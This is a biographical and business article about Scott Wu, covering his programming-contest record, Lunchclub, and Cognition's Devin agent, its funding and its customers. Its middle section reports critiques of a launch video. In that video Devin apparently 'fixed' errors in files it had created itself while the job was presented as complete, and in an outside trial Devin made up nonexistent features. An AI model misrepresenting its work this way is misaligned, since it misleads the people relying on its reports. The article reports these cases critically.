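# Scott Wu: from competitive programming champion to chief executive of Cognition

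## Programming contests, Harvard and Lunchclub, to 2022

Scott Wu is an American entrepreneur from Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and the co-founder and chief executive of Cognition. The company makes Devin, an AI coding agent that takes a software task and plans, writes, runs and tests the code itself. Cognition raised money at a $26 billion valuation in May 2026, according to the podcaster David Senra.

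Before he founded companies, Wu was one of the strongest contest programmers in the world. He came to contests through his brother Neal, who is about five years older. In August 2025 he recalled on Cheeky Pint, an interview show hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe, that he entered his first mathematics contest in second grade, in the division for seventh-graders. He won nothing and was very upset, but he trained for a year, came back and won an algebra division. In 2011 he became national champion in MATHCOUNTS, the main US mathematics contest for middle schools, according to Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*. A clip of him at a mathematics contest went viral in 2024. By 2011 Neal had already won three gold medals in programming, in 2008, 2009 and 2010, according to AoPS Wiki's *AoPS Community Awards*.

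### The International Olympiad in Informatics

Neal won those medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly world contest in algorithmic programming for secondary-school students. Countries send teams of up to four, but each contestant works alone. On each of the two contest days, contestants have five hours for three tasks. *Teen Mathletes Do Battle at Algorithm Olympics* (Fagone, 2010) describes the start of one such day in Canada, when 315 teenagers, each at their own workstation, tore open their envelopes at the same moment.

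A task states a problem and sets limits on time and memory. The contestant submits a program, and a computer runs it on prepared input files and checks the answers. Contestants get no marks for tidy code. Until 1994, according to the International Olympiad in Informatics website, a human evaluator sat at the contestant's machine, typed in the test data and read the output off the screen.

The problems look like puzzles, and the hard part is usually recognising a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form. In *Team USA Brings Home the Gold from IOI 2014*, Dean (2014) gave an example from the US qualifying contests, which he directs. A driver has two navigation apps that use different maps, and each gives a warning whenever the driver leaves its preferred route. The task is to find the route to the destination that triggers the fewest warnings in total.

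A program could try every route, which works on a toy map and takes practically forever on a large one. The fast solution starts by computing, for each app *i* and each junction *x*, the shortest travel time *d_i(x)* from *x* to the destination on that app's map. Suppose a road from *a* to *b* takes time *w_i(a,b)*. The road lies on one of the app's best routes exactly when

*w_i(a,b) + d_i(b) = d_i(a)*.

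If the equation fails, the app gives a warning. The program can therefore label every road with the number of apps that give a warning about it (0, 1 or 2), then look for the route with the smallest sum of labels. That is another shortest-path problem, so the whole solution takes three runs of a textbook algorithm. Dean's example came from the silver division, the middle one of three in the US contests at the time, and IOI tasks are much harder.

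Partial scores matter a lot at the IOI. Each task is worth 100 points, for a maximum of 600, and the organisers divide a task's points among groups of tests of rising difficulty. In the example above, the program that tries every route would earn the points for small maps and lose the rest. The top half of the field receives medals, and about one contestant in twelve receives gold, according to Wikipedia's article *International Olympiad in Informatics*. National contests have already filtered this field, but a contestant can win gold without solving everything.

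Wu won gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics three years running. The olympiad's official statistics show that 26 of 310 contestants won gold in Italy in 2012. The lowest gold score was 364, so Wu scored at least that. In Brisbane in 2013, the threshold rose to 480, and 25 of 299 contestants won gold, according to the same statistics. Nobody got a perfect score that year, and the winner finished on 569, the University of Queensland (2013) reported.

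In Taipei in 2014, Wu scored the full 600 points. The threshold for gold was 449, and 32 of the 311 contestants reached it, according to the International Olympiad in Informatics. Dean, who led the US team and had been watching the live scoreboard, wrote that Wu completed the first day's tasks in two hours and the second day's in three, with five hours allowed each day. Dean added that even the judges had not expected anything like it.

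Two other contestants also scored 600. CPHOF's *IOI (37 contests)*, a results archive for competitive programming, lists a three-way tie for first place in 2014 between Wu, Ishraq Huda and Yinzhan Xu. Short biographies of Wu tend to omit the other two. AI Engineer's *Scott Wu*, a conference speaker's profile, has him "placing first with a perfect score", and the investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Scott Wu & Russell Kaplan on the New Era of Software Abundance*, calls him world champion at 17. Neither description is false, but the IOI ranks by points alone, so contestants with perfect scores tie even if one finishes much faster. Dean's timings suggest that Wu had plenty of time left, but Dean gives no timings for Huda or Xu. Shared first places are not especially rare, and CPHOF also shows four-way ties in 1993, 1998 and 2005.

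In the 2013–14 season, about 2,500 students took part in the six online rounds used to select the United States team for the IOI, and the best two dozen went to a training camp at Clemson University in South Carolina, according to Who's On The Move's *Contest Brings Some of Nation's Brightest Students to Clemson University*. Four of them went on to the IOI in Taipei. Wu had attended the camp four years in a row. He scored 1,000 out of 1,000 in one of the qualifying rounds, in December 2012, according to results published by USACO, the USA Computing Olympiad.

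His teammates in 2014 were Andrew He, Joshua Brakensiek and Steven Hao, who later co-founded Cognition with him. All three also won gold. A local profile from August 2026, Capital Area STEM's *LSU Math Circle Inspires Founder of Cognition, World's Fastest Growing AI Company*, instead names Alexandr Wang, Johnny Ho and Jesse Zhang, all now well-known founders, as his IOI teammates, but none of them was on the 2014 team. Wu gave a looser and more believable account on Cheeky Pint, saying that they all competed in mathematics and programming in the same years and knew each other.

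Wu and his brother each have three IOI golds, though the same profile calls Wu the greatest American gold medallist in the contest's history. CLIST, a site that tracks programming contests, credits Andrew He with 18 medals from major contests, eight of them gold, and Wu with nine, six of them gold. Wu's total is the second highest among American individuals.

### Later contests and the Codeforces rating

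At Harvard, Wu competed in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the world contest for university teams of three. Harvard came third at the 2016 World Finals and won a gold medal, according to the university's engineering school. The ICPC awards gold to its top four teams, so "third place" and "gold medal" in his biographies refer to the same result. In 2021, when he was in charge of technology at a start-up, he also finished third in Google Code Jam, an open contest that Google ran until 2023.

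The number that contest programmers quote most often about him is his peak rating of 3,350 on Codeforces, which Wikipedia's *Scott Wu* gives. Codeforces is a website that runs frequent programming contests and rates everyone who enters. The method is a relative of the Elo system in chess. If one contestant has rating *A* and another has rating *B*, the first should finish ahead with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

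After each contest, ratings rise for people who did better than the formula predicted and fall for those who did worse. Names turn red at 2,400, a level most regular users never reach, and the title of legendary grandmaster begins at 3,000. Under the formula, a contestant rated 3,350 is expected to finish ahead of one rated 2,400 about 237 times for every time they finish behind.

Wu's peak rating stands out less among the very top contestants. A recent Codeforces ranking had a rating of 3,792 in first place and 3,376 in tenth. A contestant at Wu's peak would beat the leader about 7 percent of the time. Comparisons across years are rough, though, because a rating measures contestants only against others competing at the time.

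### How he trained

In 2020 Wu opened a question-and-answer thread on Codeforces under his handle, scott_wu. Much of it is banter, but he also wrote that he started programming at 12, began to compete seriously at 14, and had solved a number of problems "somewhere in the thousands".

His advice changes with the level of the person asking. He tells beginners to put in time solving problems, entering contests and reading the published solutions, without worrying about which topics to cover. That eventually stops working, and the contestant then has to study particular topics deeply and practise on problems of the right difficulty. Someone close to a red rating told him they had learned all the usual techniques and could not improve further. Wu replied that many people stall there, and that he got past it by being consistent and making no excuses for failure. If he missed that a problem called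 for binary search (finding a value by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in), he had to work out what in the problem should have suggested it. If his code for a standard data structure had a bug, he practised writing that structure until the bug never came back.

Wu said that he reads the solution to a problem as soon as he gets stuck, then asks himself how he could have found the idea. Many other strong contestants recommend struggling for a long time before looking up the answer. He also thought that most people try too few small cases by hand, since a pattern may appear only at sizes larger than two or three.

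All this is one champion's account of himself, and readers can't tell from it how much of his success came from his method and how much from talent, an early start or an older brother with three golds. Wu gave his brother, Neal, a good deal of the credit, writing that few people in his hometown cared about contests and that having a role model in the house really helped.

### Addepar and Harvard

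Wu left high school after his junior year to work in the San Francisco Bay Area for Addepar, a company co-founded by Lonsdale that makes software for wealth managers. AI Engineer describes his job as performance engineering, or making existing software run faster. Wu said on Cheeky Pint that four teenagers started there as a group in 2014. One was Alexandr Wang, whom he had met at MATHCOUNTS in sixth grade and who went on to found the data company Scale AI. Wu says Wang was the first of their circle to start a company, and thinks his example encouraged others to do the same.

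After about a year he enrolled at Harvard and chose economics. In the 2020 thread he explained that he had not picked computer science because he had already done a lot of programming and wanted to learn about other fields, such as quantitative finance and public policy. He wrote that he enjoyed Harvard because it gave him softer skills and general knowledge after years of thinking about little except contests. He left after two years, and said he did so more to pursue an opportunity than to get out of school.

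Published biographies disagree about nearly every step of Wu's education. An older copy of his Wikipedia entry gives him a Harvard BA, while Capital Area STEM says he graduated from high school in his junior year and skipped college. Wu's own statements settle the question. He wrote in 2020 that he "ended up dropping out anyway", and in 2025 he told Collison that he had a middle school degree but had finished neither high school nor college. Contest records are consistent with this. USACO in 2012 and the Clemson camp list in 2014 both put him in the high-school class of 2015, and he left for California a year before that class graduated.

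The Twenty Minute VC's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on Acquiring Windsurf* (2025) calls Wu a founding engineer at Scale AI, and Senra repeats the claim, but it looks doubtful. Wu did not mention the job when he described his early career to Collison, even though they were discussing Wang at the time, and AI Engineer's profile does not list it either. Wu may have worked there briefly, or someone may have confused Addepar, where he and Wang were colleagues, with Scale AI, which Wang founded afterwards.

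The Twenty Minute VC also lists Wu as a member of the US mathematics and physics Olympiad teams. He is not among the six Americans in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* for 2014, or on the rosters for 2012 and 2013. Competing in both mathematics and programming was possible, as Brakensiek won a silver medal in mathematics the same summer as his gold in programming. Perhaps the biography refers to one of the larger training squads.

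### Lunchclub

Wu left Harvard for Lunchclub, a professional networking service that he co-founded in 2017 with Vlad Novakovski, a former vice-president at Addepar. Wu was chief technology officer. He wrote in the Codeforces thread that Lunchclub aimed to make relevant professional connections using data and machine learning. The software picked two people who might be useful to each other and set up a meeting, so members did not have to search through profiles as they would on an ordinary networking site.

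Wu said he chose a start-up because of what he disliked about the alternatives. Academic research offered deep problems and independence, but feedback came slowly, and he liked to build things. Large technology companies offered hands-on work and clear progress, but too much of it was "completing tasks" and too little was "solving problems". He saw a start-up as somewhere between the two. His friends were also going into start-ups. He thought that joining or founding an early-stage start-up had become the most common career for American IOI contestants, with academia second among the contest programmers he knew.

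Another user asked how somebody gets from contest programming to an AI company. Wu admitted that comparing algorithmic puzzles with business problems sounds silly, and said that they are very different. But he thought some skills carried over, namely revising code quickly, being familiar with data and statistics, and adapting to problems he had not seen before. He also believed that a little contest practice at weekends made him more productive at work. Two later members of Harvard's contest team similarly told Harvard SEAS that competing had made them faster coders with a more methodical approach to problems. All three did well at contests, so they are likely to think well of them.

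Lunchclub was a fair test of how far such skills go, because matching people lacks most of what makes a contest task tractable. A contest task has a correct answer that a computer can check within seconds. With no such answer to check against, Lunchclub finds out whether a match worked only after the two people have met, and they may disagree. Any benefit, such as a new job or an investor, may take months to appear. The company also needs enough of the right people to sign up first, and a faster algorithm does not help with that.

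Wu's list of what he had learned by 2020 covered finding a product that people want, "hacking on growth", maintaining quality as the service grew, and adapting to COVID. Only maintaining quality resembles an algorithmic problem. He gave no figures for users or revenue. Forbes put him on its 30 Under 30 list that year for co-founding Lunchclub, which suggests the company had some visibility but is weak evidence of how well its business was doing.

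At Lunchclub, Wu recruited from the competitive programming world. The company hired engineers and interns from anywhere in the world, including some competitive programmers, and Cognition later did the same.

On Cheeky Pint in 2025, Wu argued that founding a company had become harder for people straight out of college. Sharp independent thinking used to beat experience, he said, but now many founders have both. People can learn how to structure equity, raise money and hire a first team, then use those skills again. He was talking about founders in general, but this describes him quite well. He went into Lunchclub at about 20 with a year of engineering work behind him, and came out with five years of practice in those skills.

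Wu left Lunchclub in June 2022, for family reasons according to Capital Area STEM. He returned to Louisiana and began to plan a generative AI company.

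## Founding Cognition and launching Devin, 2023 to 2024

Wu had already helped to build a start-up from scratch when he founded Cognition with Steven Hao and Walden Yan. Both, like Wu, had won gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics. Hao, Wu's teammate in 2014, studied mathematics and computer science at MIT and was one of the first engineers at Scale AI, according to Turing Post, a newsletter about AI. Yan, who is several years younger, won his gold in 2020 after what he described as more than 1,000 hours of training. He then worked as an early engineer at Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, and dropped out of Harvard to work on Cognition full time.

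Published accounts differ on when the founders started. David Senra's notes to his interview with Wu give August 2023, in a New York apartment. *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation* (Mollman, 2024) and the founders' LinkedIn pages give November. Wu also said November in a conference talk, *The Making of Devin* (2024), and placed the start in a shared house in Burlingame, California. After that the group moved back and forth between New York and the Bay Area, renting a slightly bigger Airbnb each time.

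The two dates may refer to different events. August may be when the founders first agreed to form a company, perhaps with a different product in mind, and November fits the start of work on a coding agent. The Wall Street Journal's *A Peter Thiel-Backed AI Startup, Cognition Labs, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that Cognition "was first conceived as a crypto company" and changed course as AI took over Silicon Valley. The newspaper gave no details, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the local profile, which says Wu was planning a generative AI company from 2022. Wu did not mention a crypto phase in the talk.

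### Hiring from programming contests

In March 2024 Cognition had about ten people, who had won ten IOI gold medals between them. Wu and his brother Neal had won six of them. Andrew He, another member of the 2014 team, had joined too. The company also said its staff had experience at Google DeepMind and the self-driving car companies Waymo and Nuro.

Wu argued that such a team had an edge because teaching an AI to program is itself a deep algorithmic problem. This is plausible for building the agent, but much of the work customers would give it is nothing like a contest task. It involves installing software, reading documentation and finding out why a server will not start. The team's first prototype, however, solved competitive programming problems.

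### The bet on whole tasks

Most AI coding products in 2023 completed code that a programmer had started typing. Wu and his co-founders bet that the next products would be agents that handle whole tasks.

An agent has to be much more reliable than a text completer, whose bad suggestions a programmer can ignore, because an early mistake can ruin everything the agent does afterward. If an agent makes 100 decisions and has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right, it has only about a 37 percent chance of getting them all right.

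Wu answered that code lets an agent notice its mistakes. He gave the example of a bug somewhere in a system of several thousand files. No human or AI could read it all and write down the right fix. Engineers instead add print statements, check the logs, rerun the program and narrow the problem down. An agent with its own computer can do the same, so a wrong decision need not make it fail. He also expected the underlying models to improve quickly.

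According to *Codebreakers* (Shrivastava and Nieva, 2024), the team was struggling to set up a complicated data server just before Christmas 2023 and handed the problem to its prototype. The prototype got the server working by deleting a faulty system file the team had overlooked. Yan told Forbes that this was when he realised how much software engineering would change. Until then, each founder had been building a separate agent, with names such as DevSteven and DevWalden. The founders then merged these agents into Devin.

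### How Devin handles a task

One task Wu showed in his 2024 talk was a search bar that Cognition needed for Devin's own website. A colleague called Bryce described in plain English what he wanted and where it should go. Devin started on a virtual machine that already held a copy of the company's code. Devin also had a "playbook", written instructions on how that code is organised.

Devin normally begins with a plan, which it revises as it learns more. It then edits the relevant files and runs commands, using a command line, a code editor and a web browser, the same kinds of tools a human engineer uses. To test a change, it can start the website on its own machine and try the feature, or reproduce a reported bug and check whether it is gone. Bryce told Devin not to bother testing the search bar, though Devin did report that it was having trouble with the login process.

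Devin then opened a pull request, a proposed change that a human has to accept. Bryce called it a great start and asked for a magnifying-glass icon. Devin added one, and the team merged the change. Humans wrote the request, asked for a correction and decided whether to accept the result. Wu compared several Devins working in parallel to "enthusiastic interns", who try hard, ask a lot of questions and get little things wrong.

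### The launch and the SWE-bench result

Cognition showed Devin to the public on 12 March 2024, with a waiting list for access. Wu presented videos of Devin in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024). In one, Devin read a blog post and used the technique it described to make images with hidden messages. In others, it built and published a Game of Life website, fixed bugs in open-source code, and set up the training of a language model from a link to a research repository. Cognition (2024) added on X that Devin had passed engineering interviews at leading AI companies and "completed real jobs on Upwork", a freelancing website.

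The only number in the launch came from SWE-bench, a test built from 2,294 problems that people had reported in popular open-source Python projects and that developers had since fixed. Each fix came with at least one automatic test that failed before the change and passed after it. An AI system receives the problem report and the old code, then writes its own fix. It succeeds only if all the tests pass.

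Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes running Devin on 570 of the problems, a random quarter of the total, with a limit of 45 minutes each. Engineers removed later versions of the code from Devin's machine so it could not look up the real fix. Devin solved 79 problems, or 13.86 percent. The best earlier result was 4.80 percent, by Anthropic's model Claude 2, which was told which files to edit. When a separate search program picked the files, Claude 2 solved 1.96 percent.

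Random variation in which 570 problems were chosen could shift Devin's score by about three percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap. But Claude 2 had to write a fix from the text it was given, while Devin could run code, read the error messages and try again. Cognition acknowledged that the two settings were not strictly comparable.

Devin made good use of the extra freedom. Almost three quarters of its successes took more than ten minutes. On one problem, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the problem description suggested a faulty line of code. Devin copied it in, ran a test, saw the error and corrected the line. The founders had bet on this feedback loop. But Cognition's report gave no score for the same underlying model without the loop, so readers can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the loop and how much from a better model.

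On one task that required the same edit to all of a library's data sets, Devin changed several correctly but missed two, so it got no credit. In a separate experiment on 100 problems, Cognition gave Devin the final tests in advance, and it solved 23 percent. Some of that gain reflects a flaw in SWE-bench, where at least one test requires an error message whose exact wording nobody could guess.

The result was a real advance for its time, and Cognition published Devin's code changes so others could check them. But Devin failed about six in seven problems, far short of what most people mean by "software engineer".

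### The Upwork video

The video that caused the most trouble showed Devin doing a freelance job from Upwork. In April 2024, Carl Brown published a detailed attack on it on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. Larson writes in *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing* that Brown has more than 37 years of programming experience, including at Amazon and IBM. Brown uses AI coding tools himself.

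The client wanted to run an existing computer-vision model and asked for an estimate and detailed instructions for running it on EC2, Amazon's rented servers. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports that Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the job description and told it to "figure it out". Devin therefore never received the request for instructions and did not write any. The client later made his own video about Devin's mistakes.

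Brown also looked at the work Devin did do. A long summary on the forum Hacker News lists his main findings:

- Devin appeared to repair errors in the client's code, but the files were not in the client's repository. Devin had probably created them itself.
- The repository already contained instructions that still worked after a one-line change, so the job needed almost no programming.
- Brown did what the client had asked in about half an hour, while the timestamps on Devin's work ran over many hours and into the next day.

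Some people on the forum defended the engineers, arguing that the false claim was in the video's description, probably written by someone in marketing, and not in the video itself. That defence does not work very well for Wu, because his signed launch post also said that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork "and it could do those too".

Yan, who appears in the video, replied on X on 15 April. He accepted that he had not given Devin the client's request word for word, and explained that he had been thinking of how Devin already ran on an EC2 machine. In doing so he conceded the most important point, because Cognition had claimed that Devin completed real jobs, and a client who asked for instructions would not have accepted this job as complete.

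Brown's analysis covers one job that Cognition had picked, so it cannot show how often Devin succeeded at others. Some early users were more positive. The developer and writer known as swyx used Devin for several projects and found it slow, expensive and clumsy, but still the best coding agent he had seen. He later joined Cognition.

### The 2024 funding rounds

Investors do not seem to have minded the criticism. Before the launch, Founders Fund, the venture capital firm started by Peter Thiel, had led a $21 million round that valued Cognition at $350 million. By the end of March the company had turned down offers at close to $1 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, even though it had no meaningful revenue. In April, Founders Fund led another round, of $175 million, which valued the company at $2 billion, nearly six times the valuation a few months earlier (Clark, *Six-Month-Old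 AI Coding Startup Valued at $2 Billion by Founders Fund*). Few people outside Cognition had been able to use Devin, so investors were still paying for the team and the prospect of automating software work.

### Trials by outside users

Cognition opened Devin to everyone in December 2024, at $500 a month for a team. An engineer at Liquid AI tried it on ten tasks and reported the results in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully succeeded at the simplest one and partly at another, for $212 in usage.

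The best-known trial came from Answer.AI, a research company that regularly tests AI tools for developers. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave Devin 20 tasks and published notes on each in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. They counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results.

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
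| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin did very well on the first task, moving data from the note-taking service Notion into Google Sheets and guiding the user through each menu needed to set up access. Later it spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service did not allow, and made up features that did not exist. On another task, a team member worked with Devin for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes.

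A simple calculation shows why a low success rate hurts so much. Suppose a task takes time *t* by hand, Devin succeeds with probability *p*, and a person spends time *r* explaining the task and checking the result. If the person has to do the work anyway whenever Devin fails, delegating saves time only when

*r* < *p* × *t*.

If Devin succeeds 15 percent of the time, giving it a 90-minute task saves time on average only if the person spends less than 14 minutes on the attempt. Users could improve those odds by delegating only the tasks that Devin is good at, but the Answer.AI team said they could not predict which those were. Devin completed none of the nine tasks on existing code, but with only three successes in all, there was about a one in seven chance of that happening even if Devin was no worse at those tasks than at the others.

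The trial is also limited because the team chose the tasks and judged the results itself, and because many tasks involved Answer.AI's own programming tools, which few other companies use. Husain anticipated the concern about the tools, writing that the team had given Devin plenty of documentation and that Cursor had not had the same problem. The trial is good evidence that Devin was a poor fit for this team, but weaker evidence about its success rate elsewhere. Cognition does not appear to have responded publicly to the trial.

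Forbes had written only about a month earlier that Devin succeeded at basic engineering jobs most of the time. The difference may reflect the choice of tasks, and people do learn what to delegate. The Liquid AI engineer was much happier with Devin in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), comparing it to having three to five interns. The engineer had started paying for it for personal projects, but warned that it still failed when a task became slightly more complex.

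All these results describe a version of Devin that Cognition has since rebuilt on much stronger models. The first version relied on OpenAI models. When Cognition tried OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, Devin became more likely to find the root cause of a problem, according to *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents*. Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer* reports that merged pull requests per week rose 3.5-fold after Cognition adopted Claude Sonnet 3.6, though growing use of Devin could explain part of the increase. Cognition now also trains its own coding models, and released SWE-2 Flash in November 2026.

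## Running Cognition, 2025 to 2026

As of December 2026, Wu is still Cognition's chief executive and runs the company with his co-founders, Hao and Yan, and its president, Russell Kaplan. In early 2024 the staff was about ten people, working out of rented houses. In September 2026 Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) listed hubs in San Francisco, New York and Austin, plus offices opened in the past year in six more cities, from Washington to Tokyo. Cognition got much of its business side by buying a rival, in a deal Wu agreed to over a single weekend.

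### Buying Windsurf

Windsurf made a code editor with an AI agent built in. OpenAI had tried to buy the company in 2025, but according to eCommerceNews, the deal collapsed over worries that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, might gain access to Windsurf's technology. On Friday 11 July, news broke that Google had hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and several key researchers. Google's deal was worth $2.4 billion and included a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Most of Windsurf's 250 employees stayed behind. The company still had a working product and paying customers, but its future was unclear.

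Wu told Stripe that he heard the news when everyone else did. He approached Windsurf cold that evening and concluded that any deal had to be ready by Monday. He was probably right, since staff and customers in that position start looking elsewhere. The two sides shook hands on Saturday, did the legal work through Sunday night and signed at nine on Monday morning.

Wu reasoned that each company had what the other lacked. Google had taken Windsurf's core researchers and product engineers but left its other teams intact. Cognition was strong in research and product engineering but, he admitted, "a little bit behind" on everything else. Windsurf had at least 350 enterprise customers, according to The American Bazaar, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported hundreds of thousands of daily users and $82 million in annualised sales.

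Neither company disclosed the price. VentureBeat gives an estimate of $250 million, about three times Windsurf's annualised sales of $82 million. Two months later investors valued the combined company at $10.2 billion. That was about 66 times its annualised sales, counting Devin's $73 million as of June. If the price estimate is roughly right, Wu made a very good trade, though he took a real risk that customers would leave as the founders had.

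Cognition later announced that the purchase had more than doubled its recurring revenue. Adding the acquired company's $82 million to Cognition's $73 million is enough to produce that increase, so it is no evidence that the two companies worked better together.

### Job cuts and long hours

When he announced the deal, Wu promised to treat Windsurf's employees like Cognition's own, "with transparency, fairness, and deep respect for their abilities and value".

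Three weeks later, Cognition laid off 30 of them. It let the roughly 200 who remained choose between leaving with nine months' salary and staying to work six days and at least 80 hours a week, according to *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026), which cites TechCrunch's reporting. Wu defended the policy in a memo to staff: "We don't believe in work-life balance."

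Nine months' pay was a generous way out for people who had joined a different company and did not want Cognition's hours. Wu could also argue that he had kept his promise of equal treatment if his original team already worked that way, as its early life in shared houses suggests. But 80 hours over six days is more than 13 hours a day, and going from 40 hours to 80 on the same salary halves a person's hourly pay. People with children or other duties at home would have found it hard to stay, whatever their abilities.

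The offer also seems inconsistent with Wu's reason for buying the company. He had wanted Windsurf for the functions that Google left behind, but three weeks later he offered to pay the people who performed them to leave. Perhaps he thought a smaller group working very long hours would do better, or that the product and customer contracts were worth the price without most of the staff. Sales kept growing afterwards, though not necessarily because of the long hours.

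### Funding and revenue

Investors valued Cognition at $2 billion in April 2024. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $400M+ at $10.2B valuation* (2025) reports that the valuation rose to $4 billion in March 2025. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that represented Cognition in the September 2025 round, describes the $10.2 billion as a post-money valuation, which includes the money raised in that round. Cognition published the 2026 figures itself, in *More Devins in More Places* (2026), *Do it all with Devin* and its December announcement.

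| Date | Sum raised | Valuation | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "hundreds of millions" | $4 billion | $37 million (in May) |
| 8 September 2025 | over $400 million | $10.2 billion | about $155 million (summer figures for Devin and Windsurf, added) |
| 27 May 2026 | over $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million |
| 8 September 2026 | over $2 billion | $48 billion | almost $900 million |
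| 3 December 2026 | over $3 billion | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion |

The $37 million comes from The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation*, which describes the rise to $492 million as 13-fold growth in a year. That overstates how fast Cognition's own business grew. Cognition had put Devin's revenue at $73 million in June 2025, so either it doubled in about a month or the two figures count different things. Neither figure includes the $82 million in revenue from Windsurf, which Cognition bought. Devin's $73 million and Windsurf's $82 million add up to $155 million, and revenue had roughly tripled from that level by May 2026.

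The valuation tripled between May and December 2026, and revenue nearly did too. Dividing valuation by run rate gives 52.8 for May, 53.3 for September and 55.7 for December. The last two are approximate, because Cognition rounded the run rates to "almost" $900 million and "over" $1.4 billion. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* that the December valuation also includes the new money. Without that money, investors valued the existing business at about $75 billion, or 54 times its run rate.

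Dina (2026), in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*, argued in September that the stable multiple counts against the idea of a bubble. In a bubble, investors usually pay more and more for each dollar of revenue, but Cognition's investors paid 53 times revenue in both rounds, even though revenue had nearly doubled between them. Dina still thought that multiple was extraordinary.

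A steady ratio means only that the price moved with revenue. A company has to keep growing quickly for years to justify a price of 53 times revenue, and growth usually gets harder with size. Cognition's run rate rose by about 19 percent a month between the May and September rounds and about 17 percent between September and December. So investors paid slightly more per dollar of revenue in December for a company growing slightly more slowly. The change is small and the inputs are rough, but it counts against Dina's argument.

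### What the run rate leaves out

A company usually calculates its run rate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12. On that method, a run rate of $1.4 billion means that Cognition recently took in about $117 million in a month. Its revenue was much lower in earlier months. A smooth growth curve through the published figures gives revenue of around $640 million for the twelve months to December 2026, less than half the run rate. On that estimate, investors valued Cognition at about 120 times the past year's revenue.

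The calculation also assumes that the recent month will repeat. Wu told Stripe that AI companies are moving from charging per seat to charging for usage, and a customer who pays by usage can spend less next month without cancelling anything. Some are already trying to. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* describes large companies that cap their employees' AI use and move work to cheaper models. ("Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as much AI as possible, since model labs charge by the token, a fragment of text.)

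A run rate also excludes costs, which are large for an AI agent because Cognition has to pay for the computing power each task uses. In September 2025 the company said its total net burn since its founding, the cash it had spent beyond what it took in, was under $20 million, which is very low for a company that had raised hundreds of millions. More recently, however, The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reported heavy spending alongside fast-growing revenue. Cognition did not disclose costs, profits or cash burn when it announced its three funding rounds of 2026.

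Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry's spending, asked on X in November why the company needed $5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*). The question is fair, because Cognition raised over $6 billion in 2026, many times what it probably earned that year. In May it planned to spend on refining its models, improving the product and perhaps buying more companies, and Wu said the money would let Cognition stay independent. These reasons are plausible, but none comes with a figure. Companies also raise money simply because investors offer good terms.

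### What customers report

The best-documented large customer is Citigroup, where 14,000 engineers use Devin. Jane Fraser, the bank's chief executive, gave that figure on an earnings call in October 2026, according to *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026). She said that Devin had made in-house development more efficient, that Citi had been bringing work back from outside suppliers, and that its spending on technology vendors had fallen 30 percent in a year as a result.

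In its December announcement, Cognition (2026) wrote that Devin was "driving 30% savings in tech vendor spend" at Citi and put the return at more than 20 times the cost. This is a stronger claim than Fraser made. When a bank stops paying a contractor and gives the work to its own engineers, the vendor bill falls by the whole contract, but the bank still pays the engineers. The 30 percent is therefore not a net saving, and some of it would have come from bringing work in-house even without Devin. Still, a bank's chief executive credited Devin by name to investors, which is much better evidence than a quotation on a supplier's website.

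Other customers report more dramatic results on narrower jobs. According to Cognition, Mercedes-Benz cut a project to modernise old software from eight months to eight days, and the Brazilian bank Itaú uses Devin to fix 70 percent of its security vulnerabilities automatically. The retailer Gap said Devin helped it recover millions in sales it would have lost to website problems. Cognition picked these examples, just as it picked the Upwork job in 2024. Modernising old code and patching known flaws suit Devin because they are repetitive tasks with results a computer can test.

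Cognition also uses its own products. In May it reported that Devin committed 89 percent of its engineers' code and agents in Windsurf committed the rest. This shows that the engineers hardly type code any more, but it doesn't measure how much time they spend instructing Devin and checking its work.

In December, Cognition announced that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day had risen 95 percent since September, but it gave no starting number. Merged pull requests are a better measure than sessions or lines of code, because someone at the customer has accepted the change or set up a system that does. But pull requests vary widely in size, and the figure doesn't show how many attempts failed or how many changes customers later reversed.

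Merged pull requests rose 95 percent while the revenue run rate rose by about 56 percent over the same three months, so revenue per merged pull request fell by about a fifth. Cheaper sessions could explain this, since Cognition said it had made them up to 40 percent more cost-efficient. Customers may also be giving Devin smaller jobs, or Cognition's other products may be growing more slowly than Devin.

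### Devin Bots and Cognition's own models

In November 2026 Cognition launched Devin Bots. A Devin Bot manages a whole project for days or weeks, dividing the work among several Devins, which each handle a single task. Shao gives the example of a company that has an iPhone app and wants an Android version. The Bot assigns parts of the job to Devins, then keeps the Android app up to date as the iPhone version changes.

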